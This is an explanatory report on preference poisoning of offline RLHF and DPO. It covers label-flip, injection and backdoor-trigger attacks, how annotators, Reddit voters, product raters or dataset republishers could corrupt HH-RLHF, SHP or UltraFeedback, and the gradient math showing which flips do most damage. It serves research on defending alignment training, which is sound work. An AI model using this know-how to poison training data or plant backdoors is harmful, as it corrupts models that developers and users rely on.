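# Preference poisoning of offline RLHF: corrupted comparison data and models trained without fresh feedback

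## What is offline RLHF, and what counts as poisoning its preference data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. In offline RLHF, the annotators finish before training begins, so the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons and collects no new judgements that could contradict false ones. Preference poisoning means deliberately corrupting comparisons to change what the trained model does.

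Each entry in the file is a preference pair, or comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. For example, the prompt might ask how to get limescale out of a kettle. One response recommends citric acid and a rinse, the other recommends scraping with a knife, and the annotator marks the first. The entry doesn't give a reason for the choice and usually doesn't show how close it was. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic express the strength of a preference, but they discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. With equal weights, a careless or dishonest label counts as much as a considered one.

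### From a comparison to a trained model

The two main ways of training on such pairs share an assumption about where labels come from, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

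P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the margin, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards, into a probability. At a margin of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being labeled as preferred. The better response has a 73% chance at a margin of 1 and a 95% chance at a margin of 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

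The older pipeline fits a separate model to these hidden scores. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate answers written by contractors. This model served as the reference policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. One person ranking nine responses to a single prompt produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

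OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's, so the loss is small when the preferred response scores higher. If the reward model gives the two kettle answers 1.5 and 0.5, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If the label is reversed, the same scores produce a loss of 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction.

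The last stage uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy π writes its own response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy so as to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train the reward model and about 31,000 prompts without human labels for PPO. In PPO, the final stage, human preferences reach the policy only through the reward model.

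Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a developer can skip the reward model. Their derivation is short. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response. But the formula also works backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss and the result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), averaged over the dataset:

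L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

The policy's probabilities, relative to the reference policy's, now serve as the reward. Training is ordinary supervised learning on the preference data, and the policy doesn't need to generate any responses during it.

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, a common setting, reaching a margin of 1 on the kettle pair requires the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A response's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 5% shift on each of 200 tokens produces a change about that large. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference, in the sense that the same margin requires a larger shift. The gradient of the loss determines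 how strongly each pair changes the policy, and it is largest for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

In theory, the PPO and DPO pipelines have the same optimal policy, a known result that Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) rely on in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. But PPO trains on responses that the policy has just written, while DPO on a fixed dataset uses only the two responses in each pair.

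### Fresh responses are not fresh labels

Whether a developer fits a reward model is separate from whether new labels arrive during training. People often confuse the two because DPO usually runs on a fixed file, while PPO always generates text during training. Four common set-ups show that the choice between DPO and PPO doesn't determine whether training is offline.

| Set-up | Separate reward model | Responses used in training | New labels during training | Term |
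|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | Written beforehand | None | Offline |
| Reward model fitted once, then PPO | Yes | Written by the current policy | None; the reward model scores them | Offline |
| DPO on fresh responses scored by a judge | Sometimes, as the judge | Written by the current or a recent policy | From a model or a program | Online, if the judge does not merely repeat the original comparisons |
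| Repeated rounds of human labelling | Usually | Written by a recent policy | From people | Online |

PPO with a reward model fitted once counts as an offline method because the reward model is a condensed form of the old comparisons. If false pairs have distorted its scoring, the distortion will affect every new response it scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, stress that a malicious annotator can mislabel the responses used to fit the reward model but not the ones the policy writes under PPO.

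RLHF is harder to classify as offline or online when a model judges the responses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a method by Guo and colleagues in which the current policy writes two responses at each step, a second language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is applied to the new pair immediately. The labels arrive during training, but they come from a model, so they depend on where that model's preferences came from. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe for what it calls online iterative RLHF, but its judge is a preference model built from open-source datasets, because open-source developers usually can't get fresh human feedback. If someone had poisoned those datasets, the judge could pass the corrupted preferences on to the policy.

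Developers have good reasons to want fresh responses that are unrelated to poisoning. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on open-ended requests with one fixed reward model as judge, and varied only how often they updated the response-writing model to match the model in training. The trained model won 53% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, when the responses were written once at the start, and 83% when they were refreshed at every step. Both runs used the same judge, so the gain did not come from new human judgement. A developer can therefore move "online" and get a much better model without having anyone involved who would notice a false comparison.

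For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from models that were updated roughly weekly, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and retrained. This produced 22,000 new comparisons about helpfulness and none from the harmlessness task. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure "Iterated-RLHF or Online-RLHF" and describes it as effective but expensive and slow. The new labels might not repair a poisoned model, since the old comparisons stay in the training data.

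Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently, so readers need to check what each paper means by them. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) applies "online" to reinforcement learning against an already fitted reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, treats on-policy sampling, in which the current policy writes the responses, as central. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) distinguishes "on-policy", which concerns who wrote the responses, from "offline", which means that labelling and training are separate steps. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses offline, online and hybrid learning as different problems. Bai and colleagues warn that their use of "online" is unconventional, because they trained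 a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one.

In this report, offline RLHF means preference training on comparisons collected beforehand, with no new labels added during training, whether or not it uses a reward model. The definition excludes new labels because what matters for poisoning is whether training includes any judgements that the attacker has not already had a chance to corrupt. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction, between a pre-collected dataset and real-time human feedback.

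### What the attacker changes, and why

The attacker in this literature can alter part of the dataset but not the training code or the finished model. Attacks differ in what the attacker can alter within the dataset.

A label flip reverses which response in an existing pair counts as preferred and leaves the text unchanged. Kusaka and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat, arguing that annotators receive finished responses and only choose between them. This depends on the pipeline, since Bai and colleagues had the same crowdworker write the prompt and judge the responses. Rando and Tramèr based their attacker on that arrangement, so their attacker also controls prompts. Yang, Xu and Lai state the flip problem formally. Given n comparisons and a target policy, the attacker must find the smallest set of flips such that training on the altered file gives a policy within a distance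 ε of the target. A second version caps the number of flips at a budget K. The attacker can only flip pairs already in the file, and for some targets no set of flips is enough.

Injection adds new pairs to the preference data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many pairs an attacker must add to bring an RLHF or DPO learner close to a chosen policy. They assume the attacker can write two responses with any chosen difference in the numerical features the learner uses. An attacker who can only flip labels lacks this freedom, but flipping doesn't enlarge the dataset as injection does.

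The broadest attack model is arbitrary corruption, in which the attacker inspects all N comparisons and can change the labels, responses or both in up to a fraction ε of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* by Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) uses this model. With 100,000 comparisons and ε = 0.01, the attacker can change up to 1,000 of them. Flipping labels is a special case, so a guarantee against arbitrary corruption also covers flips.

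Researchers do not always keep these categories separate. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes all its attacks as label flipping, although the attacks in half of the study also edit the prompts.

Attackers edit prompts to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's attacker wants the model to give harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe answers when it is absent, so that the developer is unlikely to notice. An untargeted attack instead makes the model worse across the board. For example, Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels in a harmlessness dataset without adding a trigger. Most of the theory studies an attacker who wants the model to learn a complete target policy, which is a demanding goal because it specifies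 the model's behaviour in every situation.

Backdoors also show why one percentage cannot describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of all comparisons that are poisoned. In the dataset of 42,537 comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues used, a rate of 0.5% is about 212 pairs. The local share is the share of poisoned comparisons among those of one kind. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, the local share among comparisons that contain it is 100%, and the model has no honest examples of how to treat the trigger.

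Attackers also differ in what they know. Rando and Tramèr mostly picked the comparisons to poison at random, which requires no knowledge of the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared random choice with "white-box" selection, which uses measurements from a model already trained on the clean data. The attacker of Nika and colleagues knows the environment, the clean dataset, the reference policy and the learning algorithm. Hardly any real annotator knows that much. Developers can still use this assumption to study the worst case, but they can't predict what a disgruntled crowdworker could do from the number of pairs such an attacker needs.

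### Honest error

People who label preference data often disagree, even when no one is attacking it. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Compared with that much disagreement, 212 false labels among 42,537, or about 0.5%, is a small number.

Much of this disagreement is expected under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the worse response sometimes wins. Two conscientious annotators judging a pair with a margin of 1.6 would agree only about 72% of the time. Real mistakes, if they fall at random, mostly weaken the measured preference. With a true margin of 1, the better response wins 73% of honest comparisons. If one label in ten is reversed at random, it wins 68%, and a model fitted to plenty of such data would find a margin of about 0.78. The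 preference keeps the same direction until half the labels are wrong.

Suppose the dataset covers ten kinds of prompt equally, and an attacker uses the same number of flips to reverse every label for one kind. The poisoning rate is still 10%, and the other nine kinds are unaffected, but for the targeted kind the better response wins 27% of the time and the fitted margin is −1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, separate random annotation noise from strategic flips for this kind of reason, since a method built to withstand random mistakes may not withstand deliberately chosen ones.

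Corruption is poisoning only if it is deliberate, but intent isn't visible in the data, and honest mistakes can cluster too. In early versions of their harmlessness task, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response. Some found this confusing and chose wrongly. These unintentional errors fell on the comparisons meant to teach the model to be safe. Mandal and colleagues let their ε cover both malicious and non-malicious corruption.

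## Who could tamper with a preference dataset, and how widely are fixed datasets used?

Many people and programs may handle a preference dataset before a developer trains on it. Somebody writes the prompts, a person or model writes the responses, another person or model compares them, and others may copy, filter and merge the result. Each of them could alter comparisons, but some could alter more than others. An annotator controls only their own labels, while someone who republishes the dataset can change any entry in the new copy.

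Three public datasets recur in research on preference training, and their labels come from different sources. HH-RLHF contains helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made for Bai and colleagues. Song, Watson and colleagues at Google audited it in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) and counted 160,800 training pairs. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains preferences inferred from Reddit votes, 385,000 in total according to Stanford's description. The third dataset comes from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human annotators.

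| | HH-RLHF | SHP | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 160,800 for training, 8,552 for testing | 385,000 | 340,025 |
| Source of prompts | Crowdworkers | Reddit posts in 18 subject areas | 63,967 prompts from six public datasets |
| Source of responses | Anthropic's models | Reddit comments | 17 models, four for each prompt |
| Source of labels | The same crowdworkers | Reddit voters | GPT-4 |

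### Paid annotators

Bai and colleagues recruited workers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. In the laboratory attacks in *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected 1–5% false comparisons, so a single prolific worker could have supplied as large a share as some of those experiments required.

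Anthropic's researchers spot-checked workers' writing rather than selecting them by the quality of their labels, guessing that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge responses well. They banned a few workers whose work was very poor. This check would not have caught someone who wrote well but labelled dishonestly. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors from Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. The test measured how well candidates recognised harmful text and responded to the preferences of different groups, but a dishonest candidate could pass this test too.

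Whoever assigns the work also has some influence, even if every annotator is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) compared models trained on two sets of honest judgements about unsafe conversations. For one set, the organiser used people's rating histories to decide who saw which item, while keeping the number of judgements per person and per item the same. All four estimates moved in the direction the organiser intended, towards flagging more content as unsafe, but one of the four uncertainty intervals included zero and another only narrowly excluded it.

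Nobody has a firm figure for how many HH-RLHF labels are wrong. Song and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare records with similar ones, and it flagged 14.9% of 1,490 randomly drawn records as faulty. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels, and the model's predictions contradicted 25% of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely labelling errors, which flagged 38.97% of 321,600 entries. That total is exactly twice the number of training pairs, so each pair was presumably counted twice.

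These percentages measure different things, and the AI judges are unreliable. When Song and colleagues gave suspicious test pairs to models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini by itself confirmed 191 errors in the test data, but all three models confirmed only 38 of those. Some errors in the training data, such as a harmful instruction preferred to a safe refusal, are ones an attacker might plant. None of the three methods can determine whether the annotator was careless, confused or malicious.

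### Votes and product ratings

SHP needed no annotators because it takes its preferences from votes Reddit users had already cast. Each entry contains a post with a question and two comments that answer it. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment counts as preferred only if it has more votes than the other and has not been visible for longer. The second condition prevents older comments from winning just because more people have seen them.

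Anyone with a Reddit account could have affected SHP's labels by voting, or its responses by commenting. But votes cast today can't change copies that developers already hold, so an attacker would have to act before someone collects a new version. A reward model that Baumgärtner and colleagues trained on SHP picked the preferred comment in 72.6% of unseen pairs, and the same kind of model scored 71.8% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The votes are thus about as predictable as paid judgements, but this doesn't show that the popular comments were more helpful.

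Chat products offer a more direct route, because many of them let users rate responses and some developers train on the ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what one ordinary user could achieve this way. The user can't write the model's responses, but can make a request that leaves the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, and then upvote the false one when it appears. Roughly even odds help because the user can't upvote a false answer that the model never gives, and training has little to reinforce if the model always gives it.

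Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-β, an open model with seven billion parameters, using 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the simulated attacker. Most runs used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of pairs. In two-option questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%, and it still reached 73% when the attacker supplied only 100 ratings against 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues infer that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, because ordinary ratings about other subjects do little to cancel them. The model's score on a short standard test of general ability hardly changed.

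The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model still gave its old answers about the invented animal and the financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, 16% of answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard attack with 200 malicious examples. This may be because, as the researchers also suggest, the model had already learned the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely, whereas the claim about the invented animal contradicted the model's usual answers.

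DPO, the method most relevant to offline RLHF, gave the weakest results, with 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 65%. They also assume that the developer trains on the attacker's ratings unfiltered, and a popular product would collect far more than 10,000 ratings. The study therefore makes a good case that one user's votes can change a small model for everyone, but not that they could change a large commercial product. Each round of training uses such ratings as a fixed file, but a developer who keeps collecting them gives attackers more chances to submit corrupted ones.

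### Labels from models, and copies of copies

GPT-4 scored each UltraFeedback response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To check its judgement, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while pairs of students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. Chance agreement was 33%, because judges could also declare a tie. By this measure, GPT-4 was about as good an annotator as a student. But because GPT-4 labelled the whole dataset, any consistent bias in its scoring affects all of it, which is less likely when many people label independently.

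An attacker could also influence what UltraFeedback covers, without changing any labels, by contributing to one of the sources of its prompts. The prompts came from six existing datasets, with 20,000 taken from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to make public.

Most developers who use UltraFeedback train on a "binarized" version instead of the original scores. In this version, the response with the highest overall score becomes the preferred one, and one of the other three is chosen at random as the rejected one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that it has 61,100 training pairs and that Zephyr-7B-β, the model in the user-rating experiments, was trained on it. The conversion discards information. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that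 picking a single winner forces a choice between helpfulness and safety whenever the more helpful response is the less safe one.

Errors in a preference dataset can also spread to its copies and to models trained on them. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, noticed a strong mismatch in UltraFeedback's overall scores while browsing the highest-rated responses. They described it in documentation on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models and datasets, and published a corrected copy. By then Zephyr was already public. The error was accidental, but a deliberate change to the same scores would have spread the same way, from the original file to the binarized copy and into a released model.

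Developers reuse public data because hiring annotators is expensive, and they often combine several sources. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes experiments with prompts from UltraFeedback, Skywork's set of 80,000, a combination of the two, and a mixture of 272,000 that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Tülu 3 model. Cui and colleagues, who created UltraFeedback, trained a reward model on it together with SHP, Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summarization data, then used the reward model to train a chat model with PPO. A manipulated Reddit vote in SHP could in principle have affected that chat model through the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that a marketing team, for example, could add pairs that favour its own products or disparage a competitor's.

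### Fixed datasets in 2025 and 2026

DPO remains in regular use. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe its adoption as growing, and *Helpful or Safe?* names Zephyr and Tülu 3 among the open chatbots trained on preference pairs. Old datasets also remain in use. In 2026, Song and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, on comparisons that Anthropic had collected four years earlier.

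The method has also spread to agents, models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks in several steps. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent entirely offline. They first taught it to imitate 33,000 records of successful searches. It then attempted each task several times, a stronger language model scored the attempts, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 comparisons for DPO. No human annotator compared the attempts, so an attacker would have to influence the scoring model, the web pages the agent read, or the finished file.

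Zhou and colleagues chose offline training mainly because of cost. When they tried reinforcement learning on the live web, they spent about $350 on search fees for 50 training steps, each taking 20 to 30 minutes. On a Chinese-language browsing test, DPO raised their agent's score from 24.2 to 26.6. That was slightly better than the 25.5 scored by an online-trained agent four times its size, but another online-trained agent of the same size reached 31.8. Offline training is attractive here because it is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't always produce the best agent.

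Of the eight rival systems in their comparison, six combined offline and online stages, one used only offline training and one used only online training. These categories don't show how many systems used DPO, since an offline stage can consist of imitation alone. "Online" here means that a system acted on the live web during training, not that it received new human labels.

Many developers now prefer to train a model on its own new responses, because old responses may differ from anything it would write. Pan and colleagues note that relying too heavily on new responses can make training unstable, so researchers have tried mixing them with older data. Even the new responses are often written to prompts from older datasets. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took every UltraFeedback prompt, had the current model write two responses, and used PairRM, a separate model that ranks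 responses, to choose between them. This replaces GPT-4's original labels with PairRM's, so any flaw in PairRM affects the training data.

The share of released models that depends on fixed comparisons is harder to determine, because developers often publish a model without its training pipeline. Seven of the eight rival agents came with downloadable weights, but only one came with its training script. Companies disclose less about their commercial products. Hillel and colleagues could not test whether commercial safeguards would stop their attack, because the safeguards are proprietary.

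### Real incidents

Some real cases come close to preference poisoning. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a conversation from chat logs in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then gave it positive feedback. A developer who converted that feedback into a label would have rewarded the harmful response. But the user may have just been pleased with the answer, and nothing indicates that they were trying to influence training.

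Manipulation of Reddit by companies more closely matches the commercial motive that Baumgärtner and colleagues describe. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites reporting by Jason Koebler that companies use the site to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Those companies want to change what a system finds when it searches, which doesn't require access to its training data, but they are working on the same site that supplied SHP's votes.

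Neither case is a confirmed example of someone deliberately corrupting comparisons to change a released model, nor is the scoring error that Argilla found. Outsiders would struggle to confirm such an attack because they would usually need the developer's own copy of the comparisons.

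## How does one false comparison change a model trained with DPO?

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and each comparison pushes the parameters in some direction. A false label reverses that direction. It also changes the strength of the push, which on some pairs is several times greater than it would have been with the true label.

### The gradient of one pair

Write m for the margin in the DPO loss, which is β times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, each taken relative to the reference policy. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference policy stays fixed during training, so m depends on the parameters only through the two log-probabilities log π(y⁺ | x) and log π(y⁻ | x). The chain rule then gives the gradient:

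∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient. The bracket is the direction that makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's effect in that direction. The weight is close to 0 when the model already agrees with the label by a wide margin, 0.5 when it ranks the two responses equally, and close to 1 when it ranks the rejected response much higher.

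When Rafailov and colleagues tried the update without the weight on a summarization task, the model produced the same word over and over. But the loss can't distinguish a correctly labeled pair that the model ranks wrongly from a pair with a wrong label.

Suppose the model has learned to prefer citric acid to the knife in the kettle pair by a margin of 2. With the correct label, the pair's weight is σ(−2) = 0.12. If someone flips the label, the margin in the loss becomes −2, so the weight is σ(2) = 0.88, about seven times as large, and the pair moves the model in the opposite direction. In general, for a margin of m, the flipped label's weight is e^m times the correct label's.

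| Margin in favour of the better response | Weight with the correct label | Weight with the flipped label | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

A false label therefore has the most influence when the model strongly favors the response that the label marks as worse. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weighting risky because a large disagreement between model and label may mean that the label is wrong, yet DPO gives such a pair more influence.

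An attacker can exploit this. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of the study described earlier, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs by the margin that a cleanly trained model gave them. Poisoning the top-ranked pairs worked much better than poisoning pairs at random. Which pairs are clearest depends on the model. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and for Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would have to guess which pairs to flip.

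### The same shift at every stage of training

The last column of the table shows something less obvious. A flip removes the push that the correct label would have given and adds a push in the opposite direction, and the two weights always add up to 1. The total change that a flip makes to the gradient is therefore

∇L(flipped) − ∇L(correct) = β · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

where y⁺ is still the response that the honest annotator preferred. The margin has dropped out of the formula. Whether the parameters still matter depends on the bracket, and so on the kind of policy.

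Most of the theory uses log-linear policies. Here a fixed function ψ turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, its features, and the policy gives the response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where θ is the list of parameters. To picture this, imagine freezing a language model and training only its last layer. Let v = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the two responses' features. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to one is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

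log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) = θ · v

The gradient of the right-hand side is v, which doesn't depend on θ, so flipping the label shifts the gradient by βv whatever the current parameters are. Yang and colleagues proved this in their paper on efficient attacks and built those attacks on it. Anyone who knows the features can compute every flip's effect on the gradient before training starts, and the effects of several flips add up. The attacker therefore has to choose vectors from a fixed list so that their sum comes close to a target. The number of flips needed depends on the vectors' lengths and directions.

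Flipping a label has no effect in this setting when the two responses have identical features, because the log-linear policy cannot tell them apart. This was true of 35,256 of the 160,000 SHP pairs on which Yang and colleagues later tested defences.

The fixed shift seems to contradict the claim that flips on clear pairs do the most damage, since a flip changes the total weight by 1 on every pair. The two fit together once direction comes in. If the reference policy is log-linear too, with parameters θ_ref, the margin on a pair is

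m = βv · (θ − θ_ref)

The vector θ − θ_ref is everything the model has learned from preference training so far, and βv is the flip's shift. A pair has a large margin when its shift is long and lines up with what the model has learned. Training moves against the gradient, so flipping such a pair pushes the parameters back towards where they started, in proportion to m. A flip on a pair with a margin of 0 can produce an equally long shift, but at right angles to what the model has learned, so it adds something new without undoing earlier learning.

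An attacker who wants to erase what the honest data taught should therefore choose pairs with large margins, while one with a different goal needs pairs whose shifts point towards that goal. In the SHP experiments, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in different ways, trained log-linear DPO on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Direction mattered more than length in this test. The divergence was 0.041 for random flips, 0.155 for flips on the pairs with the longest shifts, and 0.289 for flips chosen so that their shifts added up towards a particular target, although only 42% of these targeted flips were on pairs with the longest shifts.

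### Neural networks and reward models

In a real language model, the bracket in the formula for the shift depends on the parameters, so the formula is still exact but the shift changes during training. Yang and colleagues list three difficulties this creates for an attacker. First, the attacker has to compute a separate gradient through the whole network for each pair. Second, the calculation is valid only at one setting of the parameters, so even if the attacker makes the poisoned gradient zero at the target policy, training might never reach that policy. Third, a neural network's loss generally has many low points, so a small remaining gradient at the target doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be close to it.

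There is little experimental evidence so far on how much the shifts change in practice. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features, with 30% of the labels flipped, and repeatedly recomputed which pairs would have the longest shifts. The 30% of pairs with the longest shifts contained 40.9% of the flipped pairs at the start and between 41.5% and 45.8% at the last check, depending on the defence used. This is a modest change, but results from such a small network are weak evidence about a model with seven billion parameters.

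The same identity holds for reward models. If a reward model is linear, with r(x, y) = φ · ψ(x, y) and parameters φ, flipping a label shifts the gradient of its loss by v for any value of φ, which differs from log-linear DPO only in lacking the factor β. If the reward model is a neural network, the shift again depends on the parameters. So the effect of a single flip on the gradient gives no reason to think that DPO is easier to corrupt than a reward model. However, a distorted reward model affects the policy only through a second stage of training, which the identity doesn't describe.

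### Local share

One flip competes with the honest labels on similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of one kind, and the model can tell this kind from others but can't tell its members apart. Honest annotators would all choose the same response, and an attacker flips a fraction q of the labels. At a margin of m, the honest labels push with a total weight of (1 − q)σ(−m) and the flipped ones push back with qσ(m). Training settles where these are equal:

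(1 − q) · σ(−m) = q · σ(m)

Since σ(m) / σ(−m) = e^m, the best-fitting margin is

m = log( (1 − q) / q )

The margin is about 2.2 at q = 0.1, 0.85 at q = 0.3, and zero at q = 0.5. Above q = 0.5 it becomes negative, and at q = 0.9 the model prefers the wrong response by about 2.2. When one label in ten is false, the margin stops growing at 2.2 because each false label then gets nine times the weight of each true one. This cancels the effect of having nine times as many true labels.

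Liang and colleagues proved a more general version that allows for honest annotators disagreeing, as they often do. If annotators would prefer the better response with probability P, and a fraction q of labels is flipped at random, the best-fitting DPO model assigns that preference a probability of P + (1 − 2P)q. The probability shifts by 2q · |P − ½|, so here too the pairs with the clearest preferences change most. With one label in ten flipped, a 95% preference falls to 86%, while a 55% preference falls only to 54%.

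Experiments with random flips also suggest that the preference weakens but keeps its direction. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to complete film reviews positively, using only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. With 40% of the labels flipped, the formula gives a margin of 0.41, which still favours the positive review. After 1,000 training steps, the completions scored an average of 0.88 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.99 after training on clean labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) directly compared DPO on flipped labels with DPO on clean ones. The model trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. A win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm.

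The fraction q in these formulas is the share of flipped comparisons among pairs of the same kind. The backdoor attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the dataset. If those flips were spread evenly over pairs of one kind, the margin could still reach 5.3, a 99.5% preference for the right response. But the attack flipped every triggered pair, so the formula gives log(0/1) for those pairs and their margin has no lower limit.

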